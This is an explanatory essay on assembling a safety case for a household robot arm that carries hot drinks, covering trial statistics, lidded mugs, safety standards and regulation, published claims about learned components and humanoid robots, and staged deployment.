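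All 60 final trials include a reach, because ordinary deliveries would almost never contain one. Before the first trial, the team randomly selects the conditions for the trials, including the foam hand's direction, height, speed and timing. *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies friction, weight, object placement and the number of obstacles. The team could vary similar conditions by using wet and dry mugs, different amounts of cold water and a cluttered counter. The team also spreads the trials over several days and has different people move the hand.

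*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses conditions such as table height and camera angle as testing proceeds, to learn as much as possible about a policy's performance within a budget of 100 real trials. This is a good way to map an arm's weaknesses, but it would be a mistake here because the simple bound no longer applies to the results.

The team also keeps the policy, the filter and the hardware fixed. It counts a violation if any part of the arm or the mug touches the foam hand, or if dyed water lands on the paper around the hand. Two people grade the videos separately, and any trial they disagree on counts as a violation.

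If none of the 60 trials ends in contact or a spill, the rate of such accidents is below 4.9% per reach with 95% confidence. At about seven reaches a year, that allows at most one accident of this kind about every three years. Observing 60 reaches in ordinary use would take about 60,000 deliveries. However, the yearly figure depends on the guess that one delivery in 1,000 includes a reach, and a real person may move differently from a foam hand on a stick. For spills unrelated to a reach, the same 60 trials give a bound of 4.9% per delivery, which is nearly one a day.

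Suppose the mug touches the hand in the 31st trial. If the team changes nothing and the remaining 29 trials are clean, it reports one violation in 60 and a bound of 7.7%. If the team fixes the filter before continuing, the count starts again, and 29 clean trials give a bound of 9.8%. The repaired arm is probably safer, but the team would need more trials to show it.

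## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

If all 60 final trials are clean, the kitchen team will have a hazard analysis, an audited set of demonstrations, a proof about the safety filter, and an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of reaches that end in contact or a spill. The team must still decide whether the arm may carry hot tea in somebody's home, and no single one of these results is enough to make that decision.

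### A safety case for the kitchen arm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It divides one overall claim into smaller ones until a test, a proof or a rule of use supports each of them directly. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then identify the step they disagree with.

The team needs to define "safe enough" as a number. Suppose it allows each household at most one scald in 100 years of use. That isn't especially strict, since 10,000 households would still have about 100 scalds a year. At 7.3 reaches a year, a household has 730 reaches in a century, so at most one in 730, or 0.14%, may end in a scald. If half of all accidents put hot water on skin, as the team guessed earlier, the trials show only that fewer than 2.4% of reaches end in a scald. That upper bound is about 18 times the allowed rate,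 and showing that the robot meets the target would take about 1,100 clean trials.

A lid would take much less work. Suppose the team fills lidded mugs with dyed cold water and knocks them 150 times, as hard as the arm could, without a leak. By the rule of three, the lid fails in at most 2% of knocks. Since 2% of 4.9% is just under 0.1%, this meets the target. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the team can have 90% confidence in the combined figure.

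A safety case for lidded mugs, in a test kitchen with only adults present, might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the main ways the arm could scald someone | Hazard analysis, simulated search | A hazard nobody thought of |
| The filter slows the mug near anyone the camera detects | Proof, braking tests | A wrong distance or a missed person |
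| At most 4.9% of reaches end in contact or a spill | 60 clean trials | Trials that weren't independent |
| At most 2% of those accidents get past the lid | 150 clean knocks | A lid that someone closed badly |
| People reach the way the foam hand did (weakest link) | None | Someone grabs the mug or backs into the arm |
| Only adults come near the arm | Kitchen rules, a supervisor | A visitor brings a child |

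More foam-hand trials would lower the 4.9%, but they wouldn't strengthen the weakest part of the argument. To do that, the team has to watch how people behave around the moving arm, preferably while it carries something harmless.

Several of these steps also depend on the same camera. Google DeepMind compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but together help prevent accidents. Such measures work best when they fail in different situations. Suppose a person detector and a separate failure alarm each miss one reach in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same reach only once in 10,000. But if steam on the lens makes both fail in one delivery in 200, they will miss together about 50 times as often.

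The people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the robot, so someone outside the team should try to find flaws in the argument before anyone acts on it.

### What the rules require

The team also has to find out which rules apply to the arm. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a manufacturer that ignores a relevant one may have trouble justifying that decision after an accident.

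| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Industrial robots, not household ones |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Industrial robots that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published | Personal care robots |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Most machinery sold in the EU |

ISO 13482 is the closest match among the standards, though not a very close one. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, still cited the 2014 edition in September. That edition concentrates on mobile servant robots, robots that help people move, and robots that carry people, and an arm bolted to a kitchen counter isn't clearly any of these. ISO is also writing ISO 25874, which sets out safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. It allows for service robot users of any age or ability, which would suit a kitchen with children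 in it, but in April 2026 it was only a second working draft.

A team using a humanoid to carry the drinks would have even less guidance. Most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when standing still, according to a report from the engineering association IEEE (2025). ISO 25785-1 should fill part of this gap. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 (*How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*), which would put publication in mid-2028. But ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so the finished standard won't cover a humanoid at home.

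The Machinery Regulation is binding law. Most manufacturers will still be able to assess their own machines, but an independent body has to assess systems that ensure a safety function using machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The wording does not make clear whether this includes a network that stops learning before the product goes on sale. The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It leaves some household appliances to other EU laws, so the team would need legal advice on which law applies to a domestic arm.

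China is preparing mandatory standards for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine of them, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (周 and 张, 2026). They include standards for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. The standards haven't been written yet, so manufacturers can't design to them.

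### Why safety functions usually contain no learned parts

Emergency stops and speed limits on industrial robots are normally safety-rated, meaning engineers have designed and assessed them to a stated level of reliability. A common requirement is "performance level d", which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the known failure rates of the parts, because demonstrating it by running the robot would take three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years. They often use two separate channels, so that one broken part can't disable the function, and they keep the software simple enough to review against its requirements.

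A neural network may detect people correctly for a year and then miss every child who sits in a particular kind of high chair. Adding a second copy wouldn't help, as it can with a relay, because the copy would miss the same children. Reviewers can't trace the requirement "detect children" to particular weights, and retraining may change how the network responds to images it used to handle well. For these reasons engineers have usually kept learned components out of safety functions.

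There is a good case for allowing some learned components in safety functions. A conventional laser scanner can detect that something is 40 cm away, but it can't distinguish a toddler from a chair leg, or a steaming mug from an empty one. An arm that relied only on the scanner would have to treat all of these alike, and in a small kitchen it would stop so often that the household might stop using it or bypass the sensor. The scanner also can't protect against semantic hazards, such as a hot drink being moved towards a child. Excluding learned components from safety functions therefore leaves those hazards without any safety-rated protection.

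In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a report on assessing such components, TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for the third. A classifier with a handful of inputs might belong in the first class, whereas a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters presumably belongs in the third. A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to turn this work into requirements. The team should confirm its current stage before citing it, and a technical specification has less standing than a full standard.

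For now, it is probably best to let the kitchen arm's learned components add restrictions but never remove them. A learned detector could slow the arm when it recognises a child, but it couldn't raise the arm's speed above the safety-rated limit. If the detector misses the child, the arm is no more dangerous than it would be without the detector. A false alarm can still do harm if it makes the arm brake hard while holding an open mug. The team can't count the detector as protection in its safety case until it has measured how often the detector fails.

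### What companies have published

Google DeepMind's models have a similar role in a robot. Parada describes stopping when someone comes too close as "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". But a safety-rated stop also has to work with known reliability, and on its safety page, written for an earlier version, the company doesn't guarantee this for its models' detection of people. It also says that it hasn't tested the models on every make of robot and that users are responsible for using them safely. That is reasonable when the user is a robotics company with its own safety engineers, but a family can't take on that responsibility, so the company that sells them the arm has to.

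In September, the US robotics company Agility announced Digit 5, a humanoid robot built to work safely alongside people (Agility Robotics, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). Digit 5 is about 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, so a fall could injure someone badly. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives the most detailed account of its safety system. The robot detects people and gives visible and audible signals. An independent onboard safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection, and depending on the situation the robot avoids the person, stops or sits down. Sitting makes sense because the robot could fall over if it simply lost power. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes how another company, FORT Robotics, is adding a handheld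 stop control and sensing from outside the robot.

These mechanisms are sensible, but the account mentions no certification for them. Nobody could certify the robot to ISO 25785-1 because that standard is unfinished. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that safe work in shared spaces is still a development objective and that the first customers are due to get the robot in the first half of 2027. The September announcement is therefore better evidence of what Agility intends than of what it has demonstrated.

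Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be one in about 22,000 hours. Earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026), so those hours provide very little evidence about safety when working beside people. Digit 5 also has redesigned legs, which makes the earlier hours less relevant to it.

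Google DeepMind's best-known result from a working factory comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the company hasn't disclosed how long the task lasted, how many trials there were or how fast the line ran. Apptronik's chief executive said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, but gave no figure (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

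The 96% success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials. If it means 24 successes in 25 attempts, the failure rate could be as high as 18%, but with 960 successes in 1,000 it is probably no higher than about 5%. The figure also doesn't show whether a failure meant a bracket in the wrong container or one dropped on someone's foot.

### Releasing the arm in stages

A team that can't justify full release can start with a restricted one and collect the missing evidence. Eide and Holt, of the company Wybe Labs, propose permissions that each cover one robot, one kind of task and one site. A minor injury or a near miss suspends the permission, and any harm to a vulnerable person ends it. When something unexpected happens, the robot must first secure whatever it is holding, such as a mug.

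In Eide and Holt's example for a care institution, the robot earns a lasting permission after 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. They acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds. The 400 hours are too few to establish that rate. The limit allows one intervention in 400 hours, and a robot with exactly one could still have a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. The suspension rule may also lead staff who need the robot to stop reporting near misses, so the kitchen team should have software log them automatically.

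Under the same proposal, evidence from an institution doesn't count towards permission for a private home. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, seems to expect more from industrial experience and told Bloomberg that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". Factory hours can provide evidence that is also useful for homes, such as whether motors overheat or a safety controller crashes, but they can't show what the robot does when a three-year-old hangs on its arm.

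For the kitchen arm, the stages might be:

| Stage | Where | What the arm carries | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test kitchen, adult staff | Cold drinks in open mugs | Someone beside the emergency stop |
| 2 | Test kitchen, adult staff | Hot drinks in lidded mugs | The same |
| 3 | Volunteer homes without children | Hot drinks in lidded mugs | Automatic logging, remote help |
| 4 | Homes with children | Cold drinks first, then hot ones with lids | Automatic logging, remote help |

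A remote supervisor can notice a mug left at the edge of the counter, but can't prevent a collision that takes half a second. Supervision also hides part of the hazard rate, because when someone presses the stop button, nobody knows whether the arm would have hit a person's hand. The team can replay the scene in simulation, but should count the intervention as a violation unless the replay clearly shows that the arm would have missed.

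Each time the policy changes, the team has to decide which evidence is still valid. The lid tests and the measurements of how often people reach across remain valid, and so does the filter's proof if the filter, sensors and hardware stay the same. But the team has to replay its recorded failures and repeat the mannequin tests and the 60 reach trials. Monthly updates would require 720 reach trials a year, which is a strong reason to combine updates. However, a fix for a known hazard shouldn't wait for the next batch, so the team may have to restrict the arm's tasks until it has tested the fix.

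Eide and Holt would give less autonomy to robots that keep learning after release, because they can change without anyone deciding to update them. The kitchen arm's network should stay frozen between tested versions. In the EU, an update that the manufacturer didn't plan for and that creates a new hazard may count as a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, which can require a new assessment.

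### Field hours and the people who supply them

The team can use field data to correct its guesses. If its estimate of one reach per 1,000 deliveries is right, it should see about 30 reaches in 30,000 deliveries. If it sees 120, the expected number of accidents is four times as high, even though the arm hasn't changed. The recordings also show how people reach, which is the evidence that the weakest part of the safety case lacks.

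Field use is a slow way to establish that accidents are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a household has on average at most one scald in 100 years, the team needs 300 household-years without a scald. That would take 30 years with ten homes, or less than four months with 1,000. An arm that only just met the target would cause an average of three scalds in 300 household-years, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. An arm would have to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing.

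One objection is that measuring the risk this way exposes people to it. The 60 trials can't rule out a rate that would produce about 53 scalds in those 300 household-years with open mugs, or about two with lidded mugs. The objection is very strong against using field hours in place of laboratory tests, but weaker once the team has removed most of the danger by other means. People also scald each other without a robot, so a fair assessment would compare homes that have the arm with similar homes that don't. For someone whose hands shake, the arm might reduce the risk.

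The person who signs up for the trial can consent to the risk, but a visiting grandchild can't. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a similar concern from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who says children, pets, clutter and changing light make homes much harder than factories. The team can use cold drinks to observe most of this without scalding anyone, but people may be less careful around a cold mug than a steaming one, so how often they reach could change when the arm starts to carry hot drinks.

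The team should also decide in advance what would end the trial. At the target rate, the chance of two or more scalds in the first 20 household-years is less than 2%, so two in that period would be enough to stop the trial. A single serious scald to a child would also be enough.
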